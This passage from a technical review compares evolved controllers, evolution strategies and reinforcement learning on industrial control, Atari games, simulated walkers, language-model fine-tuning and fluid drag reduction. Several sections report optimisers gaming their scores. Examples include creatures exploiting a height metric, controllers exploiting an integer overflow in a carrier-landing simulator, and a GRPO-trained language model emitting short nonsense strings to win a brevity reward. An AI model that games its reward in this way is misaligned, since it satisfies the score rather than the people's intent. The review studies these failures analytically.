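The "plant" is whatever the controller controls, and the reference is the value the plant's output should have. The first line is a subroutine that calculates the error, and the second uses the error three times. The blocks all operate continuously and at the same time, unlike the steps of an ordinary program. A subroutine that refers to itself represents a feedback loop inside the controller rather than a recursive call.

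Recombination then rewires the diagram, and mutation can adjust its numerical values. Both make changes without predicting their effects, whereas some recent systems use a language model to propose changes.

### One run in detail

Keane and colleagues wanted a single controller for six plants of two kinds common in industry. The simplest of these plants is three lags in a row. In a lag, the output moves towards the input at a rate proportional to the gap between them, so a chain of lags responds slowly to every command. The human-designed benchmark was a set of rules that the control engineers Karl Johan Åström and Tore Hägglund published in 1995 for turning a few measurements of a plant into settings for a PID controller. The evolved tree could use four such measurements as variables, so it would also adapt to the plant.

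Scoring one candidate took 48 simulations. Of these, 36 tested the six plants with six combinations of target and disturbance. Each added a penalty of:

(1/T²) × [B ∫ t |e(t)| dt + C ∫ (t − 10T) |e(t)| dt]

Here e(t) is the error at time t, and T is the period at which the plant begins to oscillate when the feedback is too strong. The first integral runs from 0 to 10T and measures how well the plant follows a new target. The second runs from 10T to 20T and measures how well it recovers from a disturbance that begins at 10T. Both weight the error by time, so an error that lingers counts more than a brief one. B and C adjust for the size of the target and the disturbance. The other 12 simulations tested the margin of stability and the suppression of sensor noise.

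The population contained 100,000 trees, spread over 1,000 Pentium II processors. The best random tree had a penalty of 14,530.8, and after 217 generations the best evolved tree had a penalty of 15.0. This took about 21.8 million evaluations of 6.7 seconds each, or 40.58 hours with all the processors running. It would have taken more than four and a half years on a single processor.

Keane and colleagues simplified the winning tree and found a PID controller with settings very close to those of Åström and Hägglund. Averaged over the six plants, its error was 58% of the Åström–Hägglund controller's after a change of target and 91% after a disturbance. It suppressed sensor noise slightly less well on all six. The score gave no credit for suppression above 40 decibels, and on five of the plants the evolved controller lost only some of this unrewarded surplus. On the sixth, its suppression fell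 below 40 decibels.

These results come from the same six plants that the search used for scoring, so they don't measure performance on new ones. Åström and Hägglund had also designed their rules for four families of plants, while the evolved rule had to handle only two.

### Other evolved controllers and a patent

Other evolved controllers differed more from standard designs. For a plant with two lags, *Automatic creation of both the topology and parameters for a robust controller* (Koza, Keane and colleagues, 1999) compares an evolved controller with a textbook PID controller that had a filter in front. The evolved controller also used the second derivative of the signal. It was more than twice as effective as measured by time-weighted error, reached a new target in two-thirds of the time and suppressed disturbances ten times better. For a plant with three lags, Koza (1999) reports an evolved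 controller more than 7.2 times as effective as a PID design published by Åström and Hägglund.

Keane, Koza and Streeter (2002) then evolved a controller that did not have to follow the PID pattern, and it beat the 1995 rules on the plants that Åström and Hägglund had chosen as representative of industry. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) reports that a 28.8-day run produced two patentable inventions: better tuning rules for PID controllers and a group of non-PID controllers. A single US patent granted in 2005 covers both. At the machine's stated speed, that run used about 17 times as much computation as the 40-hour run.

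### What people supplied

Koza (2000) argued in *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* that an automatic method should have a high "A/I ratio", the ratio of what the artificial system delivers to the intelligence that people supply. A chess program full of expert rules would have a low ratio even if it played well, because people supplied so much of the intelligence.

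Koza argues for a high ratio for genetic programming by pointing out that many runs used only the ordinary vocabulary of the problem's field. His group evolved lenses, for example, using the standard table format for describing a lens and no theory of how light passes through one. For controllers, the vocabulary consisted of integrators, differentiators, amplifiers and similar blocks.

That vocabulary of blocks already contains a great deal of control engineering. The proportional term of a PID controller takes one block, and the integral and derivative terms take two each. Keane and colleagues count their result as a rediscovery of an invention patented in 1939, but the original inventors had to think of combining these operations without a list of useful parts. The run also depended on a modified version of a circuit simulator with 217,000 lines of code, and a person watched it and decided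 when to stop.

The score also compared each candidate with the human-designed controller of Åström and Hägglund. If a candidate did worse than that controller, the program multiplied its penalty by 20 in the 36 simulations of targets and disturbances and by 10 in the other 12. The search therefore used detailed information about how well the best human design performed, but not about the design itself.

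The best of 100,000 random combinations of the blocks still had a penalty almost 1,000 times as large as the final one, so most of the connecting and tuning came from the search. Neither half of the ratio has a unit, and its value depends on whether the blocks, the simulator and the human benchmark are counted as intelligence supplied to the run or left out as inherited knowledge. Sekanina (2005) found that evolution could produce human-competitive circuits at any level of design "if the problem is formulated in a clever way", which means much of the intelligence is in the formulation.

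Koza, Keane and colleagues (2000) also wrote that evolutionary methods have the advantage of not being encumbered by preconceptions. The run that ended with an almost standard PID controller is a poor example of this, but other results support the claim better. Koza's group evolved circuits to match the functions of six inventions patented in 2000 and 2001, and only one of the results infringed the original patent. In a similar test with six patented lens systems, again only one result infringed. The other ten results met their specifications with different designs, even though they used standard parts.

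### Computing power and the class of result

Koza claimed, based on his own group's record on five computer systems, that each large rise in computing power brought a qualitatively better class of result. The table gives the systems' speeds in petacycles (10^15 processor cycles) per day. A result counts as human-competitive if it meets one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or being publishable as a new scientific result.

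| Computer system | Years | Petacycles per day | Human-competitive results | Class of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | Many inventions patented in the 20th century |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | Circuits including their physical layout |
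| 1,000 Pentium IIs | 2000–2002 | 30.0 | 12 | Six inventions patented in the 21st century |
| The same, in runs of about 29 days | 2002 | 30.0 | Included above | Two patentable new inventions |

The computing power available for a run rose by a factor of about 130,000 from the first row to the last. This increase made new results possible, since the 40-hour run would have taken the LISP machine about 65 years.

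The classes are less convincing. A machine that the group used until 2000 could not have matched an invention patented in 2001, so part of the progression comes from when each machine was used. A patent's date is also a poor measure of difficulty. The 1,000 Pentiums matched inventions from the 21st century but also produced the PID controller that infringed the 1939 patent, depending on which problem the group chose.

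The number of results doesn't rise steadily with speed either. The Alpha system was more than seven times as fast as the Parsytec but produced only two results, compared with twelve, although the group used it for fewer years. People also extended the method between systems, for example to lay out a circuit's components and find general rules with free variables. Separating the effect of computing power from these changes would require running the same version on the same problems with different amounts of computing power. The step to 29-day runs comes closest to such a test because the machine stayed the same, but the longer runs also had a new goal.

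Koza acknowledges that computing time is hard to compare between machines and describes the relationship as a broad correlation. His larger list, which covers the whole field, grew from 36 results in *What's AI Done for Me Lately?* (2003) to 76 in 2010. It contains only successes, so it can't show how often more computing power was not enough.

### Controllers that satisfied only the score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from researchers who work with evolution on computers.

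A researcher named Krcah evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. The first score was the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air, which earned a score nearly ten times as high as before without any jump. The scores alone looked like a great success, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching the creatures move.

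These accounts can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. But they think a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common kind of surprise from evolution. Each time, somebody has to notice the problem and rewrite the score, and a count of evaluations doesn't include that work.

In another account, the researcher Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve a controller for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop it quickly without damaging it. Feldt expected the search, which ran in a simulator, to take many generations. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, and this was so easy that Feldt began to look for an error. The controllers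 had made the calculated force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a gentle landing. The low search effort was good evidence of a fault in the simulator, but not of how hard it is to stop an aircraft.

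## Evolution against gradient training on video games and simulated walkers

Koza's group measured its evolved controllers against human designs. Researchers can compare evolution with gradient training on video games and simulated walkers, because both methods can use the same simulator and the same score.

### How deep reinforcement learning took the lead

The Arcade Learning Environment runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. A program receives the screen image and the score, and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network called DQN to play from the image alone. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) says this result arguably launched deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks with many layers. DQN uses Q-learning, like the controller of the physical cart-pole, and takes the last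 four frames as input. Its larger version has over four million weights, and training it on one game took seven to ten days and 200 million frames. A3C, a policy gradient method from 2016, runs many copies of the game in parallel.

Deep learning methods performed very unevenly across Atari games. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) lists a Breakout score of 766.8 for a version of A3C, compared with 31.8 for a professional game tester. On Montezuma's Revenge, the tester scored 4,367, and none of five deep learning methods scored above 67.

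An early result also suggested that some games need little skill. In 2014, Hausknecht and colleagues evolved networks to play 61 games and gave some networks fixed random noise instead of the picture. The networks that received noise had the best score on seven games, and those that received raw pixels had the best score on five.

The usual walking tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The bodies ranged from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid whose controller takes 376 numbers as input and sets 17 joint torques. The humanoid is rewarded for forward speed and for every step without a fall, and penalized for effort and hard impacts. TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far the controller can change in one update, needed about a day to learn this task.

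### OpenAI's evolution strategy

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), researchers at OpenAI trained networks for both kinds of task without calculating a gradient. Their update is:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights, and each εᵢ is a random direction with components drawn from a standard normal distribution. Fᵢ is the return of a copy with weights θ + σεᵢ, n is the number of copies, σ sets the size of the perturbations, and α is the step size. The method keeps none of the copies, and its update adds up all the directions, each multiplied by its return.

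Suppose a controller has just two weights, currently (1, 2), with σ = 0.1. The search tests two directions and their opposites:

| Direction ε | Weights tested | Return |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | 60 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.9, 2.1) | 40 |
| (0.5, 2) | (1.05, 2.2) | 52 |
| (−0.5, −2) | (0.95, 1.8) | 48 |

The sum is 20 × (1, −1) + 4 × (0.5, 2) = (22, −12). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives (55, −30), and a step size of 0.001 changes the weights to (1.055, 1.97). If the return is linear over this small region, the four results imply a true gradient of (88, −12). The estimate is about 21 degrees off, but it still points in a direction that increases the return.

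Salimans and colleagues also tested directions in opposite pairs. They replaced the returns with ranks so one extreme trial couldn't dominate the update. Each machine stored all the others' random seeds and could recreate their perturbations, so the machines only had to exchange one number per trial.

The evolution strategy trained networks on 51 Atari games, using 1 billion frames per game, which took about an hour on 720 processor cores. It scored higher than A3C's published results from one day of training in 23 games and lower in 28. A3C used only 320 million frames, but the two methods needed about the same amount of network computation. The evolution strategy needs less computation per frame because it doesn't work backwards through the network to find a gradient or train a second network to estimate values.

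The evolution strategy trained the simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 cores (roughly 200 core-hours) and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores (roughly 240 core-hours). On six simpler control tasks, it needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as many environment steps as TRPO, a gradient-based method, to reach TRPO's final performance.

Long trials should favour the evolution strategy. A policy gradient adds randomness to every action, so the noise in its estimate grows with the number of actions, while the evolution strategy adds randomness to the weights once per trial. In Pong, the evolution strategy learned about equally fast whether the controller acted on every frame or on every fourth.

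The method also took design effort. On some games, randomly perturbed copies of DeepMind's network tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so the search had nothing to compare. Salimans and colleagues had to add a normalisation step that made untrained networks more sensitive to small changes in the picture.

### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

An evolution strategy of this kind estimates a gradient without calculating one. At Uber, Such and colleagues tested whether a search could succeed without an estimate. Their genetic algorithm kept 1,000 versions of the DQN network, each with over four million weights. In every generation, the best 20 became parents, and the best one also survived unchanged. Each child was a copy of one parent with a little random noise added to every weight.

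The table compares scores on seven of the 13 games tested. The random networks were drawn from the same distribution as the genetic algorithm's first generation, and their column gives the score of the best one found.

| | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random networks | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 or 4 hours | 1 or 4 hours |
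| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

The shorter time is for 720 cores and the longer one for a single powerful desktop computer. A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games, and DQN, the evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm on three each. Random guessing beat DQN and the evolution strategy on three games each, and A3C on six.

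In Frostbite, the player has to jump back and forth across rows of moving ice to build an igloo, then enter it for a large reward. In less than an hour, random guessing found a network that did all this and then repeated it on a harder level, scoring 3,620. The same network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 new starts, so its success wasn't just a lucky sequence of moves. Nobody had trained it to build igloos, and anyone who concluded from this, before testing it, that it couldn't build them would have been wrong.

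The comparison has several weaknesses. Such and colleagues chose five games because the evolution strategy did well on them and four because it did badly, so the 13 games aren't a fair sample of Atari. They tuned their algorithm on six of the 13 games. DQN trained on a fifth as many frames as the others, and newer versions of it existed. A3C's published scores came from games that began at positions taken from human play, while the genetic algorithm's games began normally.

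The genetic algorithm was less successful at walking. It solved the humanoid task but took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy, and Such and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Programs of forty operations

Wilson and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve much smaller controllers. Each program has 40 operations, such as adding, comparing, averaging or rotating lists of numbers, which it applies to the red, green and blue values of the screen. It outputs one number for each joystick action and takes the action with the highest number. At most 178 numbers define the program. Each run tested 10,000 candidates, for at most 180 million frames in total, not counting skipped frames.

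On eight games, these programs beat every other automatic method in the comparison. They averaged 57,400 on Kung-Fu Master, against 22,736 for the human tester and 40,835 for the best deep learning method. The Kung-Fu Master program mostly repeats a crouching punch, which avoids half of the bullets, and sometimes steps sideways. One of the researchers tried the punch by hand and scored higher than when playing normally.

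One program for Centipede ignores the screen. It holds the joystick down and left while firing, which takes the player to a corner that most enemies don't reach. Later programs dodge approaching enemies, then usually return to this strategy. Evolved programs averaged 24,708 on this game, while none of the five deep learning methods scored above 4,881.

On Breakout, the programs averaged only 13.2, while A3C scored hundreds. On Boxing, the evolved program does react to the screen and traps its opponent against the ropes. Wilson and colleagues attribute the simple strategies to scoring programs over a whole game, which means a crude rule with a good average can replace a more responsive one that evolution hasn't yet perfected. They had also tuned their search on nine games, including Kung-Fu Master, Centipede and Boxing.

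These results weaken the inference from training effort to a game's difficulty. Guessing beat DQN on Frostbite, where DQN scored only 797 points after ten days of training. That result shows how badly DQN suited the game, though DQN's score alone would have made Frostbite look very hard. Concluding that Atari games are easy would be just as wrong, because none of these low-compute searches came close to A3C on Breakout and Asterix. Those games may well need something that A3C's training supplied.

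### Walking with a linear rule

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht simplified the evolution strategy and replaced the network with a table of weights. Their controller multiplies the measurements by these weights, as the four-gain rule does for the pole. For the humanoid, the table has 376 × 17 = 6,392 weights, while the network that Such and colleagues evolved for the same body had about 167,000.

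The search tests each random direction δₖ and its opposite, then makes the update:

M ← M + (α/(bσ_R)) · Σ [r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ)] δₖ

Here r is the return and ν is the size of the perturbation. The sum includes only the b directions that produced the highest returns, and σ_R is the standard deviation of their 2b returns. With the four trials from the example above and both directions kept, the sum is again (22, −12), and σ_R is 7.2. Dividing by 2 × 7.2 gives (1.53, −0.83), so a step size of 0.02 changes the weights by about (0.031, −0.017). The step has the same direction as before, and its length would not change if all the returns were ten times as large. This matters for the humanoid because a good walker that falls early loses a large reward. Without the division, the search would have taken steps a thousand times as large by iteration 300 as at the start.

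The search also rescales every measurement to a similar range. Without this rescaling, the humanoid never learned to walk. The table shows how many environment steps, in millions, each method needed to reach a set return.

| Body | Random search, linear rule | Evolution strategy, network | TRPO, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| Hopper | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
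| Two-legged walker | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

On the humanoid, the linear rule reached an average return of 11,600, the highest that Mania and colleagues had seen in the literature. Reaching 6,000, the usual standard for solving the task, took a median of 16 core-hours, a fifteenth of what the evolution strategy used on 1,440 cores. Linear rules did worse on the half-cheetah, where random search reached 5,024 and the gradient-trained method SAC reached about 11,500 after 10 million steps.

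A return of 6,000 is also less impressive than it sounds. The humanoid earns a bonus of 5 for every step without a fall, so one that stands still for 1,000 steps gets almost 5,000, well above the 2,500 that some earlier studies had used as their standard. Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is harsher, arguing that success on these tasks depends more on exploiting MuJoCo's approximations than on learning a reasonable way to walk. Solving the benchmark with very little effort therefore doesn't show that walking is easy.

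Mania and colleagues also tried their random search on a small, unstable linear system of the kind that LQR handles. Estimating the equations of motion from data and then calculating the gains took orders of magnitude fewer trials than the search did. Random search had beaten complicated learning methods, but it was still a very inefficient replacement for control theory.

### Seeds, settings and rewards

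A random seed fixes all the random choices in a run. Most studies at the time reported results from fewer than ten seeds, often three. When Mania and colleagues ran their search with 100 seeds, it succeeded on about 70% of them for every body except the two-legged walker, for which it succeeded on only 20%. On some of the seeds that were slow to train, the humanoid hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

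If a method succeeds in 70% of runs, all three runs of a three-seed study will succeed about a third of the time, making the method look perfectly reliable. Another problem is that published step counts leave out the trials used to choose the settings. Mania and colleagues point out that trying enough step sizes on a fixed random draw can make a simple method appear to solve a problem in a single step.

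Results vary so much that it is hard to say whether evolution or gradient training is better. *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Methods in Continuous Control* (Zhang and Zaiane, 2017) compared leading methods of both kinds and found no winner. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) found that the design of the reward affects OpenAI's evolution strategy and PPO differently, so a reward designed for one can handicap the other. Mania and colleagues had already run into this problem with the bonus for not falling. The bonus probably helped methods that act randomly during training, but it trapped their search in controllers that stood still, so they removed it during training.

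### Language models with billions of weights

The networks in these experiments had at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights in language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. It needed only 30 perturbed copies per update, compared with a population of 10,000 in OpenAI's version.

Their main task was Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the evolution strategy with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Averaged over seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, GRPO by 21.4 and PPO by 17.9. The evolution strategy raised the smallest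 model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither reinforcement learning method got it above 0.5%.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols unless they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the evolution strategy, it never did this, even without a penalty. They suggest that the evolution strategy favours weights that still score well after small changes, and that exploits are less likely to keep working after such changes.

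Two later papers were less favourable to the evolution strategy. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), GRPO beat the same evolution strategy in seven of eight comparisons, covering four tasks and two small models. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which used a 4-billion-weight model, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks tested, but by only 1.5 to 5.2 points. The table shows accuracy on Countdown.

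| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6% | 74.5% |

On the Llama model, the two groups report similar scores for the evolution strategy, but their GRPO scores differ by 23 points. Much of the evolution strategy's original advantage therefore seems to come from a weak GRPO result, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO separately for each model. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, the settings or the evaluation could explain the difference. They also say the evolution strategy is within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, which doesn't fit their own result for Llama on Countdown.

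### Why thirty copies can be enough

If every weight mattered equally, 30 copies would be far too few to train billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues suggested that pretrained models need changes in only a few directions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that good specialists for many tasks lie densely around a pretrained model's weights. It cites Liang and colleagues, who found that a few directions accounted for most of the improvement in reward, and Morris and colleagues, who taught a model maths tasks by changing only 13 parameters.

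The small amount of feedback also suggests that the model has little left to learn. If each of 30 copies gets a score from 0 to 200, the scores provide at most 230 bits per update, or about 69,000 bits over 300 updates, which is far too few to specify billions of weights from scratch.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) objects that in so many dimensions nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the useful one, so a small population can hardly find it. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. For much of the training, all 30 altered copies did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

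Their explanation is that the random perturbations have almost the same length, so they all do about the same amount of damage. The remaining differences between the scores show which perturbations went slightly in the useful direction. In the simplest version of their model, an update moves the weights a distance α in the useful direction and about α√(d/N) sideways, where d is the number of weights and N the number of copies. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as long as the useful one.

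The update can still help because averaging shortens the sideways part. With their settings, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, the update moves half as far in the useful direction as a typical copy but only about an eleventh as far sideways. If the damage grows with the square of the sideways distance, the update does about 1/120 as much damage as a single copy.

Two further experiments support this account. With much smaller perturbations, some copies did beat the original, but training made far less progress because noise hid the small differences. Following only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to the size of a normal update, also worked less well than combining all 30.

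Dailey and colleagues saw the same paradox in a small image network that started from random weights, so the paradox doesn't depend on pretraining. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining a language model by evolution requires large populations. Fine-tuning with a small population therefore relies on knowledge that gradient training has already put into the model, using a great deal of computation.

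### Sideways movement and forgetting

The sideways movement accumulates during training. Hoy and colleagues treat it as a random walk, in which the squared distance from the original weights after T updates is about α²dT/N. For their model, with 4 billion weights (d), 30 copies (N) and α = 0.00075, this gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. The corresponding distances for GRPO were 1.0 and 1.8, about 90 to 100 times smaller.

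Some of this movement may damage abilities that the new task doesn't test. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates of the evolution strategy, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this experiment used one model, one small training set and one test of earlier abilities, so the model may have overfitted its training examples.

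Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row, with mixed results. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, it rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. With 100 updates per task, the evolution strategy mostly preserved what the model had learned on earlier tasks. The model lost much more of it with 300 updates, the number that gave the best accuracy on single tasks.

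## Controlling a fluid flow by all three routes

Engineers derived control laws for fluid flows long before anyone trained a network to control one, so fluid flow offers more good hand-derived controllers for comparison than games or simulated walkers do. Researchers have since tried genetic programming, reinforcement learning and coding agents on similar flows.

Moving air or water drags on every surface it passes. *Recent advances in applying deep reinforcement learning for flow control* (Vignon, Rabault and Vinuesa, 2023) divides ways to reduce this drag into passive ones, such as fine grooves on the surface, and active ones, which need energy. In active flow control, sensors measure the fluid's velocity or pressure, and the controller responds by blowing or sucking fluid through small jets, turning part of the surface or heating it. The goal may be less drag, more lift or slower heat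 transfer. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (Becktepe, Franz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Europe could cut its CO₂ emissions by more than 20 million tonnes a year by using active control to reduce drag on cars.

The equations of fluid motion are well known, but engineers can't turn them into four gains as they can for the pole. A turbulent flow is chaotic, and its state consists of the velocity at every point. Trials are also slow. In the smaller turbulent channel that Becktepe and colleagues provide, a trial of 1,000 steps takes about five and a half minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so a method that needs hundreds of thousands of trials is impractical.

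### Pushing against the measured flow

Turbulence near a wall carries fast fluid towards it and slow fluid away from it, which increases friction. Opposition control, the classic hand-derived law, works against this exchange. It measures the fluid's velocity at a small distance yₛ from the wall and blows or sucks at the wall directly below:

v_wall(x, z, t) = −α [v(x, yₛ, z, t) − ⟨v⟩]

Here x and z are the positions along and across the wall, t is time, and v is the velocity away from the wall. ⟨v⟩ is the average of v over the measuring plane, and α is usually 1. The wall blows where fluid is moving toward it and sucks where fluid is moving away. Subtracting the average ensures that the wall adds no fluid overall.

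*Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues, 2023) compared this law with a network trained by DDPG, a reinforcement learning method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Copies of the same small controller covered the wall, 256 in a small channel and 4,096 in a larger one. Each copy took as input only the flow directly above it. Each training run used the small channel and lasted 400 episodes of 3,000 steps.

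Two other experiments made the same comparison. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* (2022) reports results for a similar channel, and Becktepe and colleagues checked their own simulator against both methods.

| Experiment | Drag reduction, opposition control | Drag reduction, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Guastoni and colleagues, small channel | 26% | 43% |
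| Guastoni and colleagues, larger channel | 20% | 30% |
| *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* | 23% | 37% |
| Becktepe and colleagues | 20% | 30% |

Opposition control uses only the velocity towards or away from the wall, while the networks of Guastoni and colleagues also received the velocity along it. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag*, a linear network that received only the velocity towards or away from the wall rediscovered opposition control through training, ending up with the weight that earlier researchers had found to be best.

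The margin in the larger channel may also be overstated. Guastoni and colleagues cite an earlier result of about 24% for opposition control in a channel of the same size, four percentage points above their own baseline. They tested one of their best policies and left unsuccessful training runs out of the average learning curve. Becktepe and colleagues found that networks trained in a small channel did about as well as opposition control in a large one, while networks trained in the large channel did much worse. Those networks used a software library's default settings, so better tuning might have helped.

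None of these percentages subtracts the energy needed to drive the jets. The sensors are also unrealistic, because they sit inside the flow. In the larger channel of Guastoni and colleagues, they are a twelfth of the way up from the wall, and a real wing has no grid of thousands of sensors in the air above it. This problem affects the hand-derived law as much as the trained one.

### Genetic programming and reinforcement learning on the same flows

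Pino, Schena and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control*, compared genetic programming with DDPG on three tasks. They also tested two simpler methods, LIPO and Bayesian optimisation, which only tune the weights of a fixed linear or quadratic control law. Both build a rough model of how the reward depends on the weights and use it to choose which weights to try next.

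In the smallest task, the controller has to calm one of two linked oscillators but can push only the other. In the next task, waves travel along a line, and the controller has to cancel them before they reach a target area. The waves it makes also travel back to its sensors and distort its measurements. The last task is a standard test in the field, a cylinder in a stream. Vortices peel off alternately from the cylinder's two sides and increase the drag. The controller reads five pressure sensors and sets four jets on the cylinder's surface, and it loses reward for sideways force so that it can't succeed by deflecting the stream.

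The table shows the average best reward over ten training sessions, with a range of 1.96 standard deviations. Higher rewards are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Method | Oscillators | Waves | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO, fixed law | −8.96 ± 0.75 | −7.26 ± 0.93 | 6.53 ± 0.34 |
| Bayesian optimisation, fixed law | −9.41 ± 1.33 | −7.10 ± 0.32 | 6.41 ± 0.89 |
| Genetic programming | −2.77 ± 1.49 | −12.06 ± 12.25 | 7.14 ± 0.86 |
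| DDPG network | −2.98 ± 1.37 | −6.88 ± 0.58 | 5.66 ± 2.64 |

Genetic programming had the best average on two tasks but needed far more trials. On the oscillators, it used up to 1,200 trials, while the other methods used 100. Its lead over DDPG there was well within the variation between sessions. On the cylinder, it needed more than 300 trials to overtake methods that ran for about 80. It then reduced the drag by 33%, although its reward was about half of the theoretical maximum of 14.5.

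The wave results in the table favour DDPG, because only its network could add a constant push that didn't depend on the sensors. When Pino and colleagues let every method do this, the others improved but still performed worse than DDPG.

For the oscillators, genetic programming found a formula that produces short, sharp pushes. The formula is explicit but hard to read, with logarithms, sines and exponentials nested several layers deep. DDPG found a regular push close to the second oscillator's natural frequency. The quadratic law, with its 20 weights, did worse. When Pino and colleagues cut it down to the three terms that mattered, LIPO needed fewer than five iterations to find a law about as good as the full quadratic one. Most of the search had gone into weights that the task didn't need, but the team had to analyse the problem before it could leave them out.

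Every training trial for a task began from the same state, so Pino and colleagues also tested the trained controllers from 100 random starts. On the oscillators, DDPG was the most consistent. On the cylinder, the evolved formulas did very well from some starts and much worse from others, which suggests that they had adapted to the one start used in training. The plain linear laws beat DDPG on the cylinder in both average reward and consistency, although they had only 20 weights and the DDPG network had 68,361.

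Tang and colleagues had earlier trained a PPO network on the same cylinder, with 236 sensors and more than 65,000 parameters. Pino and colleagues recorded 400 of its decisions and found that a linear formula reproduced them almost perfectly. This test was easy to pass, since a formula with 236 weights per jet can easily fit 400 similar decisions. But the linear laws with only five sensors support the same conclusion, because after 80 trials they reached slightly higher rewards than the PPO network did after 800. Tang's network had to cope with a range of flow conditions, which explains some of the difference. Still, the network's 800 trials and 65,000 parameters make the cylinder task look much harder than it is.

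### Laws written by coding agents

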